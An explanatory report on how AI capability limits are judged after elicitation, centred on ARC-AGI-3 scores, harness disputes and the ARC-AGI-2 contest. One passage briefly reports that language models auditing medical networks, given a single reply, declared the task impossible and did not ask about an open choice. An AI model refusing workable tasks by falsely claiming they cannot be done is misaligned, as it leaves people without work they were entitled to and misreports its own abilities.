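# AI limitations that survived better prompting, tools and scaffolding

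## What counts as a limitation that survives elicitation

Large language models learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, work through problems at length and operate other software. Nobody programs these abilities by hand, so researchers find out what a model can do mostly by testing it, and the public often hears the results as a claim that AI cannot do some particular thing.

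Many of these statements did not hold up for long. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test itself. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use this case in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* to warn about unequal test conditions.

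Lampinen used a mild form of elicitation, which is any effort to get a model to show the best it can do, from rewording a question to training the model further. Some failures disappear at the first attempt, while others have so far persisted despite a great deal of work to fix them. Telling the two kinds apart requires care about what "cannot" means.

### Performance and capability

A model's performance is what it did in one setup, while its capability is what it could do in some setup. Cognitive scientists have used a version of this distinction since Noam Chomsky's work on language in 1965, usually calling capability "competence". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with the example of Kevin, an imaginary expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he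 still has the skill. Similarly, a language model's performance can depend on factors such as the wording of the prompt, the presence of solved examples and the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into words.

Harding and Sharadin begin from a definition that they think most researchers already use without stating it: a model can do a task if there is some setup in which it reliably succeeds. Let *p(B)* be the share of suitable questions that the model gets right in setup *B*, and let *δ* be the share that counts as reliable. Then:

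- the model can do the task if *p(B) ≥ δ* for at least one setup *B*;
- the model cannot do the task if *p(B) < δ* for every setup *B*.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence about what a model can do than a successful one. A single setup that scores above the threshold refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task. If none of twenty setups does, that rules out only those twenty, and somebody may later think of another that works.

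"One success" here means one setup in which the model succeeds reliably, not just one right answer. A program that printed random words would, over enough runs, print any correct answer there is. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require that the best explanation of the output be that the model was doing the task, and not something else that happened to give the same result. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. One can check by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and by rewording the question, which should not. New questions also expose memorised answers, which are a real problem in testing. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs. Claims of success therefore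 need scrutiny too, but a few well-chosen checks can provide most of it.

Failures can mislead in more ways than successes, and researchers look for those ways less. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to doubt successes. One common problem is a test that requires a second skill besides the one under study. Hu and Frank, for instance, tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better English, and they also checked which sentence the models assigned the higher probability. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar, since that method did not require the models to judge sentences explicitly.

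A failure can also come from how text enters the model. Models receive text in chunks called tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the well-known failures to count the letters in that word as closer to a problem of perception than of thought. The rules of the exchange can also cause a failure. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models audited small medical prediction networks. Models that could send only one reply could not ask about a choice the task left open, and argued instead that nobody could do the task. Marking that reply as a wrong answer records a refusal as an inability, and the paper recommends counting the two separately.

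Nobody can prove that a model would fail in every possible setup, because a better prompt might exist that no one has written. Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure sets a lower bar. It tries several setups and concludes that the model lacks the ability if it succeeds reliably in none of them. How strong that conclusion is depends on what else could explain the failures. A single failed question may come from unstable output, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer, which is why *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) classes it as an observation and not yet a diagnosis. When a model fails across many similar questions, and the remedies that fixed its other failures don't help, a missing ability becomes the better explanation. In practice, then, saying that a model "cannot" do something is something like predicting that the next remedy will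 fail too.

### The steps of elicitation

The remedies can be roughly ordered by how much work a person has to put in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gives a similar list in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* and calls elicitation "part science, part craft".

| Step | Example | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt | Ask for the working step by step, then a single number | A better description of the task |
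| Worked examples | Put three solved problems ahead of the new one | Solutions that show the format, and sometimes the method |
| More reasoning effort | Allow a longer stretch of intermediate text before the answer | Computing time |
| Several attempts with selection | Generate 100 solutions and submit the one that a checker rates highest | Computing time and the checker's judgment |
| Tools | Let the model run Python code to count letters | Exact calculation, or facts from a search |
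| Scaffold (also called a harness) | Wrap the model in software that splits up a task, stores notes and loops until the end | Memory, a plan and a routine for following it |
| Fine-tuning | Train the finished model further on a small set of solved tasks | New parameters that reflect somebody's data |

Even small efforts at elicitation can produce large gains. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares aids such as prompts and tools by estimating how much extra training computation would have given the same improvement. If a model trained with computation *C* does as well with an aid as an unaided model trained with *C′*, the aid is worth *C′/C*. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning were worth more than 9 on many benchmarks, and a few solved examples were worth more than 26 on one language benchmark,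 though less on others. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date questions, which puts the value of its tools at more than 20. These estimates come from other people's published results on systems that are now old, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. They also stress that an aid tends to help in its own domain, as a calculator helps with sums, whereas extra training computation helps more widely.

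Human effort and computation do not rise together. Having a checker pick from 100 candidate solutions takes little ingenuity at the time of use, yet it multiplied the computation needed to run the model by about 200 in the mathematics example that Davidson and colleagues examined. Fine-tuning comes last in the list because someone has to assemble the data, although it typically uses less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

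### Whose success it is

More reasoning effort is the clearest case of elicitation, because it adds only computing time. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model called Huginn that can run more or fewer rounds of internal processing before it answers. It had to name what was too big in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and with more rounds it settled on "glow sticks" without any hint. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails a problem in her head and solves it at once with pen and paper. The pen and paper don't seem to deserve credit for her ability to solve it.

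Repeated attempts are a less clear case of elicitation, because something has to choose among them. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the probability that a hundred of them include a correct solution is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. But a simple vote among the hundred may well pick a more common wrong answer, so a checker that recognises the correct one contributes a good part of the result. Repetition also does little for problems the model almost never solves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model solves reliably from those on which its chance of success is effectively zero, with an unstable region between them. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a hundred attempts would yield a correct answer only about 0.1% of the time.

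When a model solves a problem with a tool, part of the credit belongs to the tool. Webb and colleagues had reported that language models match or beat the average person on puzzles that ask for analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that performance fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly without a Python interpreter. If a model with an interpreter solves the puzzles, the interpreter does the counting, while the model works out what to count and why. Whether that refutes Lewis and Mitchell depends on whether counting was part of what they meant to test, and Millière and Rathkopf think it was an extra demand.

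A scaffold can be anything from a notepad to most of a solution. It helps to ask whether its builder would have written the same software without seeing the task. A loop that lets a model act, read the result and try again is the same for booking a flight and fixing a bug. Software that already contains a particular puzzle's rules, or the order in which to try its moves, supplies knowledge the model did not have to find, so the builder deserves part of the credit for any success. Real scaffolds often fall between these two.

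Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of "the model" as largely a matter of convention. They identify a model with its architecture and parameters and treat everything around it as background conditions, but allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold may amount to a new model. Taken literally, their convention also makes a fine-tuned model a different model, because the parameters have changed. They distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with its help. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to write malicious software with a model that could not write it alone.

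### Three meanings of "cannot"

"AI cannot do X" can therefore mean at least three things.

- The model alone cannot do it. It may have a good prompt, worked examples and plenty of reasoning effort, but no outside program helps.
- The model with general tools cannot do it. A code interpreter, web search, stored notes and an all-purpose loop are allowed, and nothing designed for X in particular.
- No system built on the model can do it. Task-specific software, purpose-built checkers and fine-tuning on examples of X are all allowed.

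Under the earlier definition, the three claims differ only in which setups *B* count, and each set of setups contains the one before it. A success by the model alone therefore refutes all three. A success that needed special software refutes only the claim about every system, so it may still be true that the model with general tools cannot do the task. The first two claims can also differ, as in letter counting, where a model that miscounts the letters of a word unaided may still write a line of code that counts them correctly.

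Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A psychologist studying what a network learned in training cares about the model alone. An employer deciding whether to hand over a job cares about the best available system. So does a government worried about misuse, because many groups can afford to try fine-tuning. Papers often don't specify which claim they are making. Roughly half of the abstracts audited in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although a claim that omits the elicitation behind it applies only to the configuration tested.

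### Robust gaps and measurement artifacts

A measurement artifact is a low score caused by the test or its setup rather than by something the model lacks. The verb-matching result was an artifact. So is a zero given because the scoring program could not read the format of a correct answer, or because the answer key was wrong. The setup can also change scores substantially when nothing is broken. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks, by as much as 28 percentage points.

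A robust gap is a failure on valid tasks that remains after the strongest known elicitation of the best current models. This excludes failures on tasks with no solution, failures of models that newer ones have surpassed, and failures that nobody has seriously tried to remove. Because the definition depends on which methods are known and which models are current, a gap that is robust in the spring may be gone by the autumn. Calling a gap robust does not identify its cause. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* raises the possibility that models make false statements partly because training rewards confident claims, in which case a model might keep making them despite being able to do better.

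Elicitation often shrinks a failure without removing it. If a failure disappears when the same model is tested with a different setup, the old score understated what the model could do. If it disappears when a newer model is tested with the same setup, the older model probably did have the limitation.

The cases below are failures that people have worked hard to remove. For each, I consider which of the three claims still holds in late 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, is included as a contrast. The best models scored close to zero on it when it came out, but that failure did not last, so it shows what a temporary limitation looks like before it disappears.

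## ARC-AGI-3: a near-zero score that did not last

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 short computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to measure how far AI falls short of people at learning something new. People could win the games the first time they saw them, while the best AI models of the time scored under 1%. By November, at least five models had scored above 97%. ARC Prize tested several models in one setup and one model in two setups, which allows an estimate of how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better software around them.

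### The games and the people who solved them

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells on each turn and responds with one action: one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the game ar25, for example, a player may see a blue shape move three cells left while an orange one moves three cells right, and has to work out that the two mirror each other. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, movement and purposeful behaviour.

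The claim that people can solve every game means that some, but not all, of the people who tried each game solved it. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels on their first encounter with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put human scores reliably above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

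ARC Prize divided the games into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a contest on the website Kaggle. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so public and semi-private scores don't belong in the same ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%.

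### How the score works

ARC Prize compares the number of actions that the AI took on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes finding the answer by trying everything.

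At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten testers, and no level could earn more than 1 (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). ARC Prize changed both rules on 14 April. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), the baseline became the median tester, the cap rose to 1.15 times the human baseline, and ARC Prize republished fifteen of the games in new versions. Later levels count for more than early ones. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a player who finishes only the first three levels can earn at most 40%. The overall score is the average over all games.

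The strict formula alone doesn't explain the near-zero scores in March. An agent that finished every level in twice as many actions as the baseline would still score 25%. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level, so any level the agent finishes earns at least 4%. (The AI in the example above would have been stopped at 50 actions.) An agent that finished only the first two levels of every five-level game, as slowly as the limit allows, would average 0.8%. The best model at launch scored 0.50% after the April changes, so the March models rarely got past the opening levels.

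### From under 1% to 99.9%

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the first published scores with 0.37%. After the April rescoring, Claude Opus 4.6 led instead, which suggests that the order of models meant little at such low scores. The table gives the main results on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's harness, original prompt | 0.50% |
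| Spring | GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's harness, original prompt | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC Prize's harness, revised prompt | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's harness, revised prompt | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's harness, revised prompt | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

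ARC Prize could replay each game alongside the model's reasoning and look for where the model went wrong. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. Models correctly identified what an action had done but drew a false general rule from it. They mistook a new game for one they had seen in training. After beating a level, they often failed to apply what had worked to the next one.

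Claude Opus 4.8 was better at finding rules than its predecessor. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in the game ar25, Opus 4.8 stated the mirror rule by the fifth frame and cleared the level in 24 actions. Its predecessor took 136 actions and never stated the rule. In another game, dc22, Opus 4.8 cleared three levels, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another.

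Scores reached double digits with Claude Opus 5. It beat five public games that no earlier model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize was short of time and ran it only at the High reasoning setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the lead to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model wrote out reflection rules as equations, which the testers had not seen before. GPT-6 Astra took this further, turning the games into logical rules and making up its own shorthand to keep track of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

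Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on 10 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. The table doesn't list the harness used, so these scores can't safely be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models still scored very low. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November, although it had solved 81.7% of the older, static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

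### What the official harness threw away

Some of the early failure came from the setup. ARC Prize's harness plays a game as a long conversation. Each turn, the harness sends the model the record so far, and the model thinks privately before replying with an action. The harness kept the reply in the record but deleted the private thinking. The original prompt did include a note that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, which was in effect a hint to write down anything worth keeping.

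Despite the hint, OpenAI's and Google's models replied with only the name of an action, so they started every turn without notes. ARC Prize noticed this and, with the June results, announced a new prompt that explicitly invites notes. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have been somewhat better at the games than their launch scores suggest. The new prompt may also account for some of the jump from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to Sol's 7.8%, but nobody has measured how much.

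The larger discovery came in July. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, so OpenAI's staff were puzzled that it scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. They went through its attempts and found two things wrong.

One was the deleted reasoning. Even with the new prompt, Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but none of the plans and guesses that had led to them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. The other was how the harness handled long games. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell this leaves room for about 42 frames, and a hard game can run to hundreds of actions. Sol therefore lost the start of the game first, when a player tries the keys to see what they do.

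OpenAI then reran the public games through its own programming interface with two settings switched on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private thinking in the conversation. Compaction summarizes old material when the conversation grows too long, whereas the official harness would have cut that material. With both settings, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first.

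This is good evidence that the old score understated what Sol could do, because the model was the same in both runs and neither setting contains any information about the games. The size of the gain is less certain, because OpenAI had an interest in a high score and ran the test itself, on the easier public games.

ARC Prize repeated the comparison in September with GPT-6 Astra, this time on the semi-private games. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best adapter score was 99.9%, at the High setting.

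The scores at other settings fit OpenAI's explanation. Under the Standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score from 38.6% at medium effort to 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. Reasoning effort hardly mattered under the adapter, where TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". A model that loses its earlier thinking has to redo it every turn, which extra effort partly makes up for, and there is less to redo when the harness keeps that thinking. The run at maximum effort also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 under the Standard harness.

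### Harnesses built with the games in view

Memory is a modest aid compared with some others that people gave models. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from a Duke University team let the model write Python code to search its own history of moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on the game BP35 the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

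*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that perception was not the obstacle, since a harness could lift a model from nothing to nearly full marks only if the model could already read the grids and work the controls. That seems right. The second is that success with an engineered harness does not carry over to games its builders have not seen. The evidence for this is more mixed. The Decoder called TR87 a known game and BP35 an unfamiliar one, but neither is among the three games that the paper names as the researchers' targets. If that list is complete, both games were new to the harness, which worked on one and failed on the other.

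Another reason to doubt the strong version of the claim is that the same Duke team has a 50.2% entry for the public set on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly self-reported results. Perfect scores on three of the 25 games would give only 12%, so the harness carried over to many of the others unless the team adjusted it after seeing them. This doesn't show how the harness would have done on the private games, which are less like the games it was developed on.

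The other entries on the community list range from general aids to aids made for the puzzles. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, by giving it memory and tools for running code, and reported 5.2% on the public games in May. It also put as much human knowledge as it could into a "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%, but that score mostly measures what ARC Prize's own staff knew. Another ARC Prize harness replays human solutions and scores 100%, which requires no ability from a model.

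By July independent builders were reporting 99% to 100% on the public set. One agent, which reached 99.0% for about $400, has the model write a Python simulation of the game, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. That method would make sense for almost any game, so it is closer to a general tool than to a game-specific aid. But the builders reported their own scores, on games that anyone can study for as long as they like.

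### How much came from the harness and how much from the models

When Astra came out, a comparison of its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, but Astra had used the adapter and Sol the Standard harness. TNW, which had printed that comparison, later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. On the same harness, the newer model gained about 55 points in roughly two months. Adding the adapter to the same model at maximum effort raised the score by another 36 points.

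So about 60% of the 91-point rise from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra in the adapter came from the model and 40% from the harness, but this split depends on which change comes first. ARC Prize has not published a score for Sol with the adapter on the semi-private games. On the public ones, OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9. If the same factor held on the semi-private set, Sol's 7.8% would become about 22%. The harness would then account for about 15 points and the newer model for about 76, or some 84% of the rise. This assumption is rough, but in either order the newer model accounts for most of the gain, between about three fifths and five sixths.

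Anthropic's results also suggest that the models themselves improved. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on 1 June and Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's announced prompt was the same for both, so the harness can hardly explain the twentyfold increase. How much a harness helps also depends on the model. With retained reasoning, Sol reached 38.3% on easier games, while Astra came close to 100% on harder ones. If the harness had been the only obstacle, Sol would have scored much closer to Astra.

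It is harder to know what changed inside the newer models. They may have become better at learning unfamiliar things in general, or their developers may have trained them on large numbers of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this second explanation applies to its older puzzles. In one test, a Gemini model used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could train a model this way even when the test puzzles are secret, by having a model invent and solve similar tasks, checking the answers automatically, training on the successful reasoning and repeating the process, millions of times if necessary. Keeping the semi-private games different from the public ones makes this harder but not impossible. A developer who trained a model this way would have removed the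 failure on ARC-AGI-3, but not necessarily the wider weakness that ARC Prize built the games to detect.

That is one reason to be cautious about what a score near 100% shows. OpenAI presented the result as part of its case that general AI had arrived. Its *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The two statements are compatible, since parity on one set of games is a much narrower achievement than AGI.

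### The argument over fair settings

ARC Prize used a bare harness because it wanted to know how a model copes with a new kind of problem without help, as its human testers had to. If the harness were full of strategies, scores would partly reflect the ingenuity of whoever wrote them. So ARC Prize gave every model the same prompt and no tools, and kept public-set scores off the official leaderboard. (A model might still use tools of its own behind its company's interface, where ARC Prize cannot see them.) The uniform setup also makes companies easier to compare, because none of them chooses the conditions.

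OpenAI replied that no harness is neutral. Its models are trained to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its products keep that reasoning, so deleting it tests the models under conditions few users encounter. OpenAI said it had run into the same problem with other public tests, and it recommends using its products' settings to compare models.

The human baseline somewhat strengthens OpenAI's complaint. The people tested at ARC Prize's centre in San Francisco kept their train of thought between moves, so a harness that wipes the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage in what is meant to be a like-for-like comparison. ARC Prize could answer that the model was free to write notes, and that the prompt included this information after June. But Astra's 36-point gain from the adapter suggests that notes were a poor substitute for retained reasoning, even for a very strong model.

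If every company follows OpenAI's recommendation and tests with its preferred settings, however, a difference in score may come from the interface rather than the model. In the July dispute, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's figure came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. On the rough estimate of 22% above, Sol would have stayed behind Opus 5. But ARC Prize may have run Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered, in which case the official ranking had favoured Anthropic from the start.

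François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize with Knoop, rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, The Decoder reports. He accepts general settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer of the interface can use. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. With Astra, ARC Prize began to publish the results of both harnesses side by side.

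Chollet's line can be hard to apply because general aids tend to become part of the product, as *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in the spring. The paper gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first added to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. Having an agent write a simulation of its game could likewise count as outside help this year and be built into the model the next. The line is clear enough in this case, because OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, before it tried them on ARC-AGI-3.

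## New puzzles on a fixed compute budget

GPT-6 Astra's run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize. The foundation also holds a yearly contest that gives entrants $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, on machines with no internet connection, and requires them to publish their code. In 2025 the contest used ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles, and the best entry solved 24% of them. By July 2026 a commercial model was solving more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2. AI can evidently solve these puzzles, so the low contest scores need an explanation other than lack of ability.

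### The puzzles and the contest rules

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to let every shape fall as if under gravity, or to delete everything but the largest shape. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours per cell. The solver may submit two answers for each new grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

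People wrote the puzzles by hand and gave each one its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much with new ones. The rules draw only on ideas children learn very early, such as objects and simple counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. As with the games of ARC-AGI-3, this doesn't mean that an ordinary person solves them all. When an AI system reached 75% on the public puzzles, The Decoder called that well beyond human level (*The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025).

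A program could solve some of the original 2019 puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, by trying a huge number of simple rules until one fitted. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2 leaves out such puzzles and usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle. People took a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt.

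ARC Prize divides the puzzles into the same three kinds of set as the ARC-AGI-3 games, and each of the two hidden sets has 120 puzzles. Testing commercial models sends the semi-private puzzles to the companies' servers, so some may have leaked.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the target as 85% of the fully private puzzles. Entries run on Kaggle's machines without internet access, so they can't use GPT, Claude or any other model available only through a company's interface. Entrants must release their own code and methods before they receive an official score, and anything they borrow from others must have an open-source licence. In effect, an entry has to start from a model that anyone can download, or from none. The budget is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

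Apart from that, entrants face few restrictions. They can fine-tune a model on thousands of similar puzzles and build software only for solving ARC. The contest therefore allows far more elicitation than the official tests of commercial models, but the models entrants use are much weaker.

### The winning entry of 2025

Between March and November 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The winner scored 24.03%, the runner-up 16.53% and the fifth-placed entry 6.53%. The Grand Prize went unclaimed. ARC Prize (2025) put the winner's cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger describe a contest run as covering both hidden sets, 240 puzzles in all. If the $50 budget had to cover both, the limit was about $0.21 per puzzle and the winner used nearly all of it. If it covered only one set, the winner used about half.

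The winning team, NVARC, consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip maker NVIDIA. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run within the contest's limits. Two techniques accounted for much of their success.

The first was practice on synthetic puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 comes with only 400 public training puzzles, which is very little for a neural network, so the team generated many more by computer and trained on those. The budget did not apply to this training because it happened before the contest run.

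The second was test-time training, which fine-tunes a model during the test on the few solved examples that come with each puzzle. Each example is a pair of grids. The program gives the model the first grid and asks for the second, then compares the attempt with the real answer and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Because there are so few pairs, programs of this kind usually add altered copies, for example with both grids rotated or the colours swapped. After enough rounds, the parameters encode something close to a solver for that one puzzle, and the program applies it to the test grid.

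A team called the ARChitects had also used test-time training to win the 2024 contest, and NVARC built on that team's entry. NVARC then added parts of a much smaller system, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters compared with NVARC's 4 billion. The smaller model drafts an answer and revises it up to 16 times.

### Small systems since the contest

The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 by itself but only 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Other small systems show a similar drop. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, trains a 76,000-parameter network from scratch on a single puzzle, with no other data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that the engineer Vakde trained from scratch on one graphics card in an hour and a half. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger one, which took a little over four hours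 on a single data-centre chip to train and answer the puzzles.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's network | "small" | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |

Each system's score on ARC-AGI-2 is between a sixth and a little over a fifth of its score on ARC-AGI-1. Combining eight of Cognizant's networks raised the ARC-AGI-2 score to about 22%, still below NVARC's. Commercial models used to show the same drop, but GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 90% on both. Plausibly, the small systems have learned to recognise single rules and do badly when a puzzle combines several, as ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually do.

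Case and Danger went further and used no neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, writes candidate rules as short pieces of code and keeps the ones that best compress the examples, weighing each rule's length against the number of mistakes it leaves to correct. A rule that lists every output grid makes no mistakes, but it is as long as the data it explains. "Mirror the grid" is much shorter, and if it also fits the examples, it is more likely to be the rule the puzzle's author intended. The search starts from hand-written detectors for basic ideas such as shape and movement, then mutates and recombines the better candidates.

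AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what NVARC spent. That left plenty of the budget for running NVARC alongside it, and the combination scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. It is hard to tell how much AlexNot added, because NVARC's official private score was 24.03% but IntuitionLabs lists it at 27.64%, which may be its leaderboard score. The gain is about seven and a half points over the first figure and about four over the second. The combination was still more than 50 points short of the target.

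### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize kept ARC-AGI-2 in its 2026 contest and offered a $150,000 bonus for reaching the 85% target. It intends to carry the bonus over to 2027 if nobody earns it. It also added a track for the ARC-AGI-3 games under the same ban on internet access, with interim prizes for the best entries at the end of June and September.

ARC Prize (2026) describes the three June winners, all of which ran open models of roughly 30 billion parameters on the contest machines. The Duck, by Tufa Labs, won first prize. It turns the game state into Python variables, and the model plays by writing and running code. The model can choose to view the board as an image, as a grid of characters or through a tool that picks out regions. The second entry, by Reki, shows the model pictures of recent frames and asks for a short plan and the next one to four moves. It also refreshes its notes about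 every ten steps. The third, forge, works much like Reki's but generates several possible moves and chooses between them.

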